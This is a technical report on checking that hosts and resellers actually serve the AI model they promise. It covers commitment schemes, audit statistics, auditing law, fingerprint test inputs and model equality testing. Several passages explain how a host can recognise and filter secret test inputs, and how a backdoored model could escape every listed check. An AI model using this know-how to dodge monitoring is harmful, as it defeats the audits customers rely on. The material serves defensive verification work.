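Requiring two accusations seems better because one corrupt validator can no longer condemn a host alone. However, it also makes it easier for a corrupt validator to protect a cheating host, although repeated audits would probably still catch the host.

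These figures assume that the validators make their mistakes independently. They won't if all three use the same faulty reference model, or if an unannounced system prompt makes the genuine model fail everyone's test. Each validator should therefore do its own enrolment of the model and write its own questions. This triples the work and, if the validators hold the weights, creates more copies to steal.

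### Committing to the test before running it

The other protection against a dishonest validator is to let people check its work. The validator can do this without revealing its probes early by publishing a commitment to them. With the 200-question version of the same test, an audit could go like this:

1. The validator writes the 200 questions, each a choice between A and B. The promised model picks A 60% of the time, so the validator sets the rule in advance: it will accuse the host if A comes up 108 times or fewer.
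2. It puts the questions, the settings, the 60% figure and the rule in one file, adds a long random string, and publishes the file's hash with a date.
3. It sends the questions to the host as an ordinary customer. Suppose A comes up 103 times. The host has failed.
4. It publishes the file and all 200 answers. Anyone can hash the file, see that it matches the earlier hash, count the answers and apply the rule.

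This proves that the validator fixed the questions and the rule before publishing the hash. Without that proof, a validator could easily frame an honest host. It could ask 1,000 questions, receive about 600 As and 400 Bs, and then publish only 200 questions, selected so that just 100 got A. With the commitment, it has to report on the 200 questions it chose at the start.

The proof does not show that the 103 As came from the host, which would require signed responses, or that the validator kept the file from the host, since the hash would be the same either way. The validator could also commit to 100 different lists and publish only the results that suit it. The test has a false positive rate of about 5%, so an honest host would fail about five of the 100. A validator should therefore number its commitments and account for every one, including any audits it abandoned.

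Once the validator publishes the questions, they are no longer a reliable test of the live service. Before publication, the host has them in its logs but does not know which of its many requests were tests. Afterwards, it can arrange to answer those 200 questions with the genuine model, so a later pass would show only that the host can handle a published list. A second validator that wants to repeat the live test therefore needs the questions before publication, which adds another party that could leak them.

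Spent questions can still join the public set that Ristea and Mavroudis propose, and anyone with a trusted copy of the model can use them to check the 60% figure. A validator could commit to 12 lists of questions in January and use one each month, which would show that it had not tailored the later lists to the earlier results.

### When the model changes after enrolment

The 12 lists would be reliable only if the model stayed the same all year. After the developer updates the model, the validator's expected answers still come from the old version, which the host should no longer be running. An honest host may then fail the check, and a dishonest host that fails can blame an update.

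Audits by regulators have the same problem. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded changes. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it is still unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which one xAI deployed as the fix. They add that an auditor in this position has to either repeat its audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every answer as possibly coming from an uncertified system.

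The developer would do better to register each version's hash and starting date before release and give validators time to enrol it. The validator would keep the old references, so it could still settle complaints about past answers. But it would then hold several versions of the model, including unreleased ones, which are more valuable to a thief. Emergency changes would also be difficult to handle. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within four days, so a validator might barely have finished enrolling it.

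A validator cannot rely on being told when the service changes. OpenAI advised customers to treat a new system_fingerprint value as a sign that something had changed, but it now lists the field as deprecated in its documentation and omits it from its newer Responses API.

### False alarms across many hosts

A validator that tests many honest hosts will eventually accuse one of them. Suppose it tests 31 honest endpoints once each, with a false positive rate of 1%. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one endpoint fails is

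$$1-(1-0.01)^{31}\approx 0.27$$

or about 27%. With monthly tests for a year, the chance rises to about 98%, and the validator should expect between three and four false accusations.

Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit of 31 endpoints, run by nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models. It found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's own weights. Chance can't explain that many, because even at a 5% false positive rate, only one or two false alarms would be expected among 31 honest endpoints. But one of the 11 could well be a false alarm, which would be serious for the company running that endpoint.

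The validator could require stronger evidence before failing an endpoint. To keep the overall chance of a false accusation at about 1%, it would have to limit the chance for each of the 31 endpoints to about 0.03%, which means asking many more questions or missing more substitutes. It could also retest every failing endpoint with new questions and accuse only those that fail twice. If the results are independent, this cuts the overall chance of a false accusation from 27% to about 0.3%, but a test that catches 77.4% of substitutes once will catch only about 60% of them twice.

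The second test has to happen before the host learns about the first. Otherwise, a cheating host can switch back to the genuine model and pass. A retest also doesn't help an honest host that differs from the reference because of a system prompt or a permitted setting, since the same difference will probably make it fail again.

### Settling a dispute fairly

The parties should agree on most of the procedure before anyone makes an accusation. The contract should name the registered version, list the settings the host may use, and set the pass mark and the number of failures that count. If it does not specify these, the host can claim later that whatever it was running was allowed.

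After a host has failed twice, the validator should send it the questions, the answers, the times and the reference version used. The validator can't use those questions again, but the host can't defend itself against evidence it hasn't seen. The host may be able to show that a registered update took effect on the morning of the test, or that a permitted setting explains the result. If the validator bought access through a reseller, the host's signed responses might show that it sent the right answers and that someone changed them before they reached the validator.

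If the two sides still disagree, a second validator that neither side chose should run a fresh test. It should also check the first validator's reference against the developer's registered hash, because the reference itself may be wrong. Some designs let the parties settle a dispute over a single response by recomputing it, but only if the host recorded the necessary evidence when it answered.

Deciding what to tell customers in the meantime is harder. Publishing the accusation at once could ruin an honest host, while staying silent for months leaves customers paying for the wrong model. A short deadline seems a reasonable compromise, with a third party holding the disputed payments until then. The final verdict should claim no more than the evidence supports. A statistical test can support "the answers differ from those of the registered model", but usually not "the host swapped the model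 to save money". If the host is cleared, the validator should publish the correction wherever it published the accusation.

### Who could be the validator, and who would pay

If a model's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can prepare a reference and test hosts against it. Researchers such as Parikh already test commercial endpoints without asking permission. Customers can compare several validators' results, so no single validator has to be especially trustworthy. If the weights are secret, the validator needs the developer's cooperation, and customers may have to rely on the one organisation the developer gives access to.

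No candidate for validator is ideal. Accounting firms are used to confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules, but would need to hire people who understand the models. Universities have the expertise, but may lack secure storage, and their funding runs out. A marketplace that routes requests to many hosts can compare them easily, but may earn money from the traffic it would be judging. A government institute could protect the weights well, but might be reluctant to embarrass a company that also supplies the government. Zhang and colleagues expect SUMMARK to suit external audits, procurement checks, regulatory reviews and voluntary transparency programmes.

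A validator paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Illinois addresses part of this problem in its safety audits by prohibiting payment that depends on the result and barring the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and must engage one every year, so an auditor that wants to be rehired may avoid upsetting the developer.

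PublicCheck has customers buy their tests from the verification server, so the host does not pay. This removes the validator's reason to please the host, but a hospital may prefer to wait for another hospital to pay. The validator would also earn more when customers are worried. A regulator could instead charge every host a fee and assign the validators itself, which seems fairer but would require a law and a public body to run the scheme.

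### What auditing law requires

The two state laws of 2026 that deal most directly with AI auditors do not appear to require anyone to confirm which model a service is running. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and went further than both by requiring an annual independent audit. The audits start in 2028 and cover compliance with the law's section on *frontier AI frameworks*, the published plans by which developers manage catastrophic risks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

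The duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. It does not cover a company that only hosts such a model, or the small X-ray developer. The auditor must report on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer followed the section's requirements. The audit provision does not require the auditor to query the live service or compare the deployed weights with the ones the developer assessed.

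The law comes closest to this question where it requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The audit covers this duty too, so a careful auditor might ask whether the live model is the one in the report. But the report only has to give details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments. It does not have to include a hash, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides when a change is substantial, so the auditor might have little to compare the live model with.

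California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, regulates AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that the state must open a public register by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Auditors must have no interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and people can report them for misconduct. They may not seek a job with the company they are auditing during the audit. Legislators dropped a rule in earlier drafts that would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. Accountants and their firms are exempt from some independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and their existing licensing board investigates complaints against them.

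The legislature's digest of the bill lists no duty to check which model a company serves. A validator doing this check in California would have to find out whether the check counts as a covered audit. If it does, the law would give customers some protection against a biased validator, but no right to have the check done.

The standards and laws that Zhou and colleagues reviewed leave the same gap. Several come close to covering service integrity when they discuss supply chains, but there they address malicious files or components that reach the provider from outside. Three of the seven groups, including the threat lists kept by the security organisations OWASP and MITRE, also cover attackers who run up the cost of a service, but not hosts that overbill.

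## Checking a hosted classifier with secret test inputs

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, such as "healthy" or "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Many services return only the label, so a validator learns very little from each answer. If the host prunes the model or plants a backdoor in it, most pictures keep their labels, so testing a handful of ordinary pictures will often fail to reveal the change. An *integrity fingerprint* is a small set of inputs whose labels are likely to change when someone alters the model, stored with the genuine model's labels for them. The validator sends these inputs to the host and compares the returned labels with the stored ones.

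### Inputs near a decision boundary

A model's *decision boundary* is where its output changes from one label to another. Suppose a model reduces each X-ray to two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and labels it "pneumonia" if the score $2a-b$ is above zero and "healthy" otherwise. The host then compresses the model, and rounding changes the score to $1.9a-1.05b$.

| Picture $(a,b)$ | Original score and label | Score and label after compression |
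|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5, pneumonia | 4.65, pneumonia |
| (1, 1.9) | 0.1, pneumonia | −0.095, healthy |

Compression changed the score of (3, 1) more, but only (1, 1.9) was close enough to the boundary for its label to change. A real classifier's boundary curves through a space with thousands of dimensions, so the validator has to search for pictures near it.

To help owners recognise stolen copies of their models, *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) also pushes pictures across the same boundary, but controls how far past it they go. The pictures must go far enough that a stolen copy still gives them the same labels after the thief alters it, but not so far that unrelated models give those labels too.

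### Sensitive samples

The sensitive-sample method is for a validator that can read the genuine model's weights. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, an early version of a 2019 conference paper, measure how strongly the model's outputs for a picture $x$ depend on its weights $W$:

$$S(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\rVert_F^2$$

Here $f(W,x)$ is the list of outputs, one for each class. The derivative is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly, and $S$ is the sum of the squares of its entries. The method starts with a real picture and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise $S$, stopping before the picture looks too different from the original. He and colleagues did this only for the last layer's weights, because every attack they knew of changed that layer.

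A single test picture can miss some changes to the model. If a neuron outputs zero for that picture, the weights applied to its output are multiplied by zero, so changing them doesn't affect the result. The method therefore makes 100 candidate pictures and picks a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. In one example, ten pictures activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

In tests by He and colleagues, one secret test picture detected a backdoor in a face-recognition model 94.1% of the time, and three always did. Two secret pictures almost always detected that a traffic-sign model had been altered to misread stop signs, while two ordinary pictures did so only 10.6% of the time. Compressing a model's weights from 32 bits to 8 was harder to detect. One secret picture revealed it about half the time, and ten did so 99.96% of the time. In all these tests, a single secret picture was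 enough if the service returned its three most likely labels instead of one.

These percentages mostly show how much the result depends on which pictures the validator picks. He and colleagues seem to have made only one altered model for each attack, so the figures are weak evidence about other alterations. They also report no false positives, reasoning that an unaltered model always gives the same answer to the same picture, but they overlook rounding differences between machines.

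The method is also poorly suited to services that return only labels, because $S$ measures how much the outputs change. The probability of "pneumonia" can fall from 90% to 80%, a large change, without changing the label.

### How PublicCheck makes its tests

PublicCheck looks directly for changes in the label. Its verification server makes the tests and sells them to customers. It uses an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained together. The *encoder* compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, called its code, and the *decoder* turns the code back into a picture. Small changes to the code tend to alter the whole picture, for example its texture or colour, whereas changing pixels one by one leaves speckles.

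With the autoencoder trained, Wang and colleagues made the tests as follows:

1. Take about 20 real pictures and encode each one as a code $z$.
2. Search for the smallest change $\mu$ to the code that makes the genuine model give the decoded picture a different label. The search needs the model's answers but not its weights.
3. Draw new changes at random from a normal distribution centred on $\mu$ with a spread of $\sigma$, and decode the results. Some of these pictures fall just short of the boundary and some just past it.
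4. Compare each new picture with about ten real pictures of the class the model assigns it to, using a measure of how similar two pictures look. Discard it if it is further from any of them than real pictures of that class are from each other on average.
5. Choose one of the remaining pictures at random and store it with the genuine model's label.

Suppose one number in the code controls the length of the bar at the top of a handwritten 7. The bar in the original picture has length 1, and the model reads the picture as a 1 once the bar is shorter than 0.60. With $\sigma$ at 0.05, most of the new pictures have bars between 0.55 and 0.65. If the host's pruning lowers the threshold from 0.60 to 0.57, the model will read a picture with a bar of 0.58 as a 7 instead of a 1. About 23% of the new pictures have bars between those two thresholds, so seven pictures would have about an 83% chance of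 exposing the pruning.

A smaller spread puts more pictures in the gap, about 50% of them if $\sigma$ is 0.01. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where a single test picture caught 65.1% of altered models with $\sigma$ at 0.01, 59% at 0.05 and 30.3% at 0.5. But a smaller spread takes more computing. Making one natural-looking face picture took 44 seconds at 0.01, 9 seconds at 0.05 and about 1 second at 0.5. They estimated that a sensitive sample took about 369 seconds, including the selection step.

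About a quarter of PublicCheck's candidate pictures passed the check on appearance. Only 1% of sensitive samples would have passed it.

### The claim of full detection

Wang and colleagues report catching every altered model with fewer than ten queries. They tested classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and faces sorted by gender (FFHQ). The alterations were pruning and three ways of planting a backdoor (BadNet, TrojanNN and Clean-Label).

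Two test pictures detected over 93% of the backdoored digit models, 97.9% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models and almost all the backdoored face models. Five pictures detected every backdoored or pruned model on every data set. Seven were enough even when the server made all its tests from pictures of a single class. Randomly chosen ordinary pictures detected 10% to 20% of the backdoored models and slightly fewer of the compressed ones.

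Extra pictures helped more than independent draws would. If one picture catches 59% of alterations, two independent ones should catch about 83%, but two caught about 95% in these tests. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that each picture lies near a different part of the boundary, so a second picture often catches what the first misses.

The claim holds only if the host cannot recognise the tests and answer them with the genuine model. Wang and colleagues tried several automated ways of telling their tests from real pictures. A classifier trained on up to 2,000 leaked tests per class did no better than guessing, and they concluded that a dishonest host would have to give up. Hoque and colleagues later reached the opposite conclusion. Their recogniser, made for a host that knows the validator is using PublicCheck, identified 98.1% of the tests and wrongly flagged 1.0% of ordinary pictures.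 The two teams used different models and mostly different pictures, but a validator choosing a method should plan for a host that can recognise the tests.

### Why sensitivity gives a test away

Hoque and colleagues also proved that any test more sensitive than an ordinary picture must be recognisable to some extent. Let $T$ be a collection of possible alterations, and let $s_T(x)$ be the probability that picture $x$ changes label under an alteration drawn at random from $T$. The *excess sensitivity*, $\Delta_T$, is the average of $s_T$ over the validator's tests minus its average over ordinary pictures. If the tests (fingerprints) come from a distribution $P_F$ and the ordinary (genuine) pictures from a distribution $P_G$, the theorem is that

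$$\mathrm{TV}(P_F,P_G)\ge|\Delta_T|\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{BA}_{\text{opt}}\ge\frac{1+|\Delta_T|}{2}$$

TV is total variation, the distance used earlier to compare two models' answers. $\mathrm{BA}_{\text{opt}}$ is the best possible *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of tests a recogniser identifies and the share of ordinary pictures it correctly labels as ordinary. Guessing scores 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading because tests are rare, so a recogniser that labelled every picture ordinary would nearly always be right.

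Total variation is also the largest gap, over all properties, between the shares of the two groups that have the property. One such property is changing label when altered. If 29.35% of tests have it and only 7.1% of ordinary pictures do, the total variation between the two groups must be at least 22.3 percentage points.

The bound on accuracy follows from this. Suppose a recogniser flags a share $t$ of the tests and a share $g$ of the ordinary pictures. Its balanced accuracy is

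$$\frac{t+(1-g)}{2}=\frac{1+(t-g)}{2}$$

The best recogniser maximises $t-g$, and the maximum equals the total variation distance. With a gap of 22.3 points, its balanced accuracy is at least $(1+0.223)/2$, or about 61%.

The proof holds however the validator made its pictures and however natural they look, so a better generator cannot change the result. But 61% is not far above guessing, and a host with such a weak recogniser would miss many tests or send many customers' pictures to the genuine model. The theorem gives only a minimum, so Hoque and colleagues ran experiments to find out how much better a host could do.

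### How often the tests catch an alteration

They compared five methods, including sensitive samples and PublicCheck. The other three were IBSF, which searches for points where several classes meet; SDBF, for places where the boundary is steep; and MiSentry, for pictures on which the genuine model disagrees with a set of altered versions. They ran each method on nine pairs of models and data sets, combining three image models with CIFAR-100, ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) and a set of traffic signs. For each pair they made 30 altered models, five for each of six kinds of alteration, and tried 500 test pictures per method and 500 ordinary ones.

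The table shows how often a picture's label changed before any host tried to filter out the tests. The last column is calculated from the PublicCheck rates, assuming the seven pictures are independent.

| Alteration | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck | Ordinary pictures | Chance that seven PublicCheck pictures catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light retraining of the last layer | 0.01% | 2.46% | 0.24% | 16% |
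| Changing the label of one chosen picture | 18.88% | 5.61% | 0.86% | 33% |
| Backdoor | 30.61% | 49.76% | 6.44% | 99% |
| Flipping up to five bits in the weights | 0.03% | 25.74% | 2.33% | 88% |
| Quantisation to 8–4 bits | 18.76% | 51.72% | 21.09% | 99% |
| Pruning 5–40% of the weights | 9.68% | 40.84% | 11.61% | 97% |
| Average | 12.99% | 29.35% | 7.09% | |

The results broadly support Wang and colleagues' claim for the alterations they tested, backdoors and pruning. Smaller alterations often go undetected with seven test pictures. A host can change the answer for one particular picture and still have about a two-in-three chance of passing.

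Sensitive samples did much worse in Hoque and colleagues' tests than in He and colleagues'. For four of the six alterations, their labels were less likely to change than those of ordinary pictures. One of the four was retraining the last layer, the layer whose weights the method is designed to monitor. Hoque and colleagues adapted the released code and used different models, which may explain part of the difference. The results still suggest that a method that works against a few attacks may not work against others.

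### What filtering costs the validator

A host can filter requests, using the genuine model to answer every one it recognises as a test. The validator then sees a wrong label only if the recogniser misses a test and the label returned differs from the genuine model's. For PublicCheck's test pictures, filtering cut the rate of wrong labels from 29.35% to 0.3844%. The rate would have been 0.551% if the recogniser had missed tests at random, so the tests it missed tended to be those less likely to change label. For ordinary pictures, the rate fell only from 7.095% to 7.011%, because the recogniser rarely flagged them.

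If each picture changes label independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of seven changes label is $1-(1-p)^7$. For PublicCheck without filtering, this is $1-0.7065^7\approx 0.91$. The table compares the three cases.

| Test pictures | Rate of label changes | At least one change in seven | Pictures needed for one change, with 95% confidence | Pictures needed for ten changes, with 95% confidence |
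|---|---|---|---|---|
| PublicCheck, unfiltered | 29.35% | 91% | 9 | 50 |
| PublicCheck, filtered | 0.3844% | 3% | 778 | 4,082 |
| Ordinary, filtered | 7.011% | 40% | 42 | 221 |

The 4,082 and 221 are Hoque and colleagues' figures, and the rest follow from their rates in the same way. Requiring ten changes is more cautious than PublicCheck's rule that one unexpected label is enough, and it gives an honest host some protection against stray rounding differences. By either standard, a validator checking this host needs about 18 times as many PublicCheck pictures as ordinary ones. The other four methods also require more pictures than testing with ordinary ones. MiSentry needs the fewest of the five, at 2,589 for ten changes.

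The 91% figure is somewhat too high because it treats every alteration as average. If the six kinds of alteration are equally likely, the average of the separate chances in the previous table is about 72%. A host picks one alteration, so a validator concerned about subtle ones should plan for far more than seven pictures, even if the host does no filtering.

### When the tests keep their advantage

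Filtering works much less well if the host does not know which method was used to make the tests. When Hoque and colleagues trained a recogniser on tests from the other four methods, it caught 54.4% of PublicCheck's tests on average and fewer than 17% on ImageNet. The host did worst with a recogniser trained only on MiSentry's tests, which caught about a quarter of PublicCheck's. In that case, a validator could get ten label changes with 66 PublicCheck pictures, compared with 221 ordinary ones.

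Keeping the choice of method secret therefore helps, but probably not for long. Choosing at random among the published methods does not help much, because a recogniser trained on all five detected 98.7% of PublicCheck's tests without information about which method was in use. A validator with an unpublished method would reveal examples of its tests whenever it showed a host the evidence for a failed test. A real host could also use the timing of requests and the history of each account, which Hoque and colleagues' recognisers did not use.

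Another option is to make the tests less recognisable. Hoque and colleagues first narrowed the range of uncertainty that MiSentry allows in the model's answers, using one model on ImageNet. The share of tests the recogniser caught fell from 95.0% to 72.4%, but the share that changed label also fell, from 26.8% to 17.6%. If being caught and changing label are independent, about 1.3% of tests exposed an alteration before the change and 4.9% after it. The improved rate is still below the 7% average for ordinary pictures.

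They then designed a new method, MAZE, which keeps its pictures close to ordinary ones in the model's internal representation. A recogniser built for MAZE caught only 60.5% of its tests, but these included the 26.2% of pictures that MAZE failed to change suitably and used unmodified. Without those, the figure rises to 76.4%. The pictures that MAZE did change were also only slightly more sensitive than ordinary ones. They changed label 7.19% of the time, so even without filtering, a validator would need 216 of them for ten changes, compared with 221 ordinary pictures.

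The theorem explains only part of this. Sensitive samples have an excess sensitivity of 0.059, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of 52.9%, yet the recogniser for them reached 99.8%. Hoque and colleagues attribute much of the difference to traces that each method leaves in the pictures it makes. The theorem allows that a future method could leave fewer traces and keep a useful part of its sensitivity. MAZE is one failed attempt at this, and the findings cover only these five methods, close variants of them, and the models and alterations tested.

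### Testing with ordinary pictures

For now, a validator that expects the host to filter should probably use ordinary pictures and send more of them. If they come from the same source as customers' pictures, their excess sensitivity is zero, and the host can't distinguish them from customers' pictures by the pictures alone. They should not come from a public data set, because a host could store the genuine model's answers in advance.

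A hospital can use the scans it already sends to the host as test inputs. The validator could run a random sample of them through its genuine copy of the model and compare the labels with the ones the hospital received. The host would receive no separate test requests, so it could not treat the tested scans differently. But the hospital would have to either share patients' scans with the validator or let the validator run the genuine model on the hospital's machines, which the developer might refuse.

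Ordinary pictures also rarely reveal subtle alterations. At the detection rates in Hoque and colleagues' experiments, a validator would need about 350 ordinary pictures for a 95% chance of noticing that the host had changed the label of one chosen picture, and about 1,250 for the same chance of noticing light retraining of the last layer.

A validator is more likely to detect an altered model if it chooses carefully which real pictures to send. *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) describes a way to choose them when the validator has copies of all the models the service might be running. Suppose a validator has the genuine model and 30 altered versions, and finds a photograph that the genuine model labels "fox" and 18 of the altered versions label something else. If the service returns "fox", the validator can rule out those 18. It then picks the photograph that would rule out the most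 of the remaining 12, and continues until no altered versions are left. Maho and colleagues found that fewer than three photographs were often enough to identify a model in a known set.

The pictures are unmodified, so they carry no traces of a generator, and Maho and colleagues argue that a host would find them harder to reject. But the theorem applies to them too. If the chosen pictures change label more often than ordinary ones, a host can in principle tell the two groups apart, perhaps because the chosen ones are unusually hard to classify. Hoque and colleagues did not test such pictures, so it is unclear how well a host could recognise them in practice. The method can also miss an alteration that is not among the 30.

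None of these tests would catch a host that used a backdoored model only for pictures carrying the backdoor's secret mark and the genuine model for all others. A host wouldn't do this to save money, since running both models would cost more than running the genuine one alone. But someone who plants a backdoor to get a particular X-ray or face past the model may be willing to pay the extra cost.

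## Checking a hosted language model from its text

A language model samples its tokens, so it can give different answers to the same question. A validator therefore can't check the service against one stored correct answer, as it can with a classifier's labels. In the earlier example, the promised model picks A over B 60% of the time and a cheap substitute picks A 40% of the time. If the service answers "A" once, the promised model is only 1.5 times as likely as the substitute to give that answer. Fifty answers give much stronger evidence, because the validator can compare how often each choice comes up.

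Longer answers contain more information, but that information is hard to use. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to distinguish four models' answers from those of their 8-bit copies. Accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, even with 10,000 training examples per version. In earlier work, such classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same series with about 80%.

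Asking a model what it is doesn't verify its identity either. The models in this study usually named their family and developer correctly, but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. When given a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama, other models usually did.

### Model equality testing

In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the validator sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to its own copy of the published weights. It collects several answers to each prompt from both and compares the two sets. If the service is running the same model, its answers should resemble the copy's answers as closely as the copy's answers resemble each other.

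This requires a *string kernel*, a function that scores how alike two pieces of text are. The one that worked best for Gao and colleagues counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of answer $y$, $L$ is the maximum length, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) then compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

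$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

$P$ is the reference's distribution of answers and $Q$ is the service's. $y$ and $y'$ are answers from $P$, $z$ and $z'$ are answers from $Q$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The MMD is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are the same.

Suppose the prompt is "Describe the sky in two words", each word is one token, and the validator collects three answers from each side.

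| Source | Answers |
|---|---|
| Reference | clear blue, clear blue, pale blue |
| Service | dark grey, dark grey, dark blue |

The three pairs of reference answers share 2, 1 and 1 words, an average of 4/3. The pairs of service answers also average 4/3. Of the nine pairs that combine a reference answer with a service answer, three share the word "blue" and six share no words, for an average of 1/3. The MMD is therefore 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 2.

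To judge whether 2 is large, the validator runs a *permutation test*. If both sides run the same model, it does not matter which side each answer came from, so the validator can pool the six answers and calculate the MMD for each of the ten ways to split them into two groups of three. The original split gives 2 and the next highest gives 0.89. The *p-value*, the probability of an MMD of at least 2 if the models are the same, is therefore one in ten, or 10%.

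Six answers can't give a p-value below 10%, so they aren't enough to accuse anyone at the usual 5% level, even though the two sets look quite different. With five answers from each side, there are 126 possible splits, and the p-value can be as low as 0.8%.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked each model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, in five languages, by up to 50 tokens each. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power to detect copies with lower precision or a text watermark was 77.4%. A kernel that counted only identical answers did worse, because two 50-token answers are hardly ever identical. The test had more than 50% power against a model after only 42 steps of fine-tuning. It also detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between two closely related Llama models.

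The test is weak in some cases, which the median doesn't show. Cai and colleagues used a similar set-up and found that the test caught an 8-bit copy of a smaller model less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, which is the false positive rate.

### What audits of hosts have found

Gao and colleagues ran the 2024 audit mentioned earlier, in which 11 of 31 Llama endpoints failed. They used a 1% significance level and passed an endpoint if it matched either the full-precision or the 16-bit weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Amazon Bedrock had the next most failures. The endpoints of Azure, Deepinfra and Together all passed. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together.

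A host could fail the test while running the right model. Gao and colleagues describe Perplexity's answers as less varied than the reference's, which a host could cause by ignoring the temperature the customer asked for. In one example, the reference named various publishers and dates for a book, while all three of Perplexity's answers gave St. Martin's Press and 1988. The difference was still large by MMD, with Perplexity's Llama 3 8B as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

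Those models are now old, but later audits of commercial hosts have also found frequent small differences. In a 2025 spot check of companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, *DiFR* found that Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged from a 16-bit reference more than other hosts did. A different tokeniser or chat template (the markup placed around each message) could explain this just as well as poor service. In Parikh's October 2026 audit, small differences were common, and the only clear swap was the Llama 4 Maverick endpoint that served Gemma 4.

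Parikh reported the case to the host and OpenRouter on 14 October. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick, but did not explain why the token counts it billed matched Gemma's. OpenRouter found the requests in its records and reproduced the counts the next day. By 20 October the endpoint was no longer listed.

Unofficial resellers look much worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on each of three "shadow" services, out of 17 that researchers had used. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint check, and three more gave answers unusually far from the official model's. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through all three resellers.

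The three services were chosen partly for their popularity, so the failure rate may not hold for the other 14. A fingerprint match also shows only which model is probably answering. A customer would have little chance of recovering money from these sellers, because individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the paper was finished.

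### One-word answers

A validator that checks many endpoints regularly needs a cheap test. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) relies on the fact that language models are bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, a model gives certain numbers much more often than others, and these numbers differ from model to model. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks in four languages, including naming an animal and flipping a coin. For half of these task-and-language combinations, the most common answer came up at least 71% of the time.

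The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* measures the difference between two models' answer distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If one model answers "heads" 90% of the time and another 60%, the divergence is about 0.09. The validator averages the divergence over all the tasks and rejects the service if the average exceeds a cut-off.

The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the cut-off where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors. It was 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with only eight combinations, which required about 120 one-word answers. Collecting the full set cost 21 cents per model. A real audit would probably make more errors, because each of Bruckner's genuine cases compared two halves of the same model's answers, collected over the same period. When he compared different hosts of the same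 model, the answers in 10 of 34 pairs differed more than those of different models typically do.

Parikh's 96 one-word questions serve a slightly different purpose. They identify which of 94 known models an endpoint most resembles, using the score

$$\text{score}(m)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log\frac{k_j+0.1}{r_j+0.1\,v_j}$$

The sum runs over the endpoint's $J$ answers. For answer $j$, $k_j$ is how many times model $m$ gave the same answer to the same question when Parikh built the model's profile, $r_j$ is how many times he asked it that question, and $v_j$ is the number of different answers the question received across all the models, plus one. The model with the highest score is the best match.

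Suppose model X answered "petrichor" to "Name a smell" six times out of eight, model Y never did, and $v_j$ is 10. If the endpoint returns "petrichor", the fraction is 6.1/9, or 0.68, for X and 0.1/9, or 0.011, for Y, so this answer favours X by a factor of 61. The added 0.1 keeps a single new answer from ruling a model out.

From forty answers, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time. System prompts lowered accuracy, but with 31 questions asked four times each, it still identified 91% to 94% of models that had a system prompt. Testing all the endpoints cost $7.20.

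The method always picks the nearest known model, so a small change of settings is unlikely to make it misidentify the model, but it is also bad at detecting such a change. If the endpoint runs a model that isn't among the 94, the method assigns it to the most similar known model. A validator could use this kind of test to look for outright swaps and an equality test to look for degraded copies.

### Models with secret weights

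Model equality testing needs a reference, but nobody outside the developer can run a closed model such as Claude. A validator checking a reseller can use the developer's official API as the reference. Miao and colleagues designed their test for this situation. It uses five questions that ask for a choice from a fixed list of letters, numbers or colours. The validator asks the official API each question 1,000 times and records how often it gives each answer, then asks the reseller each question 50 times.

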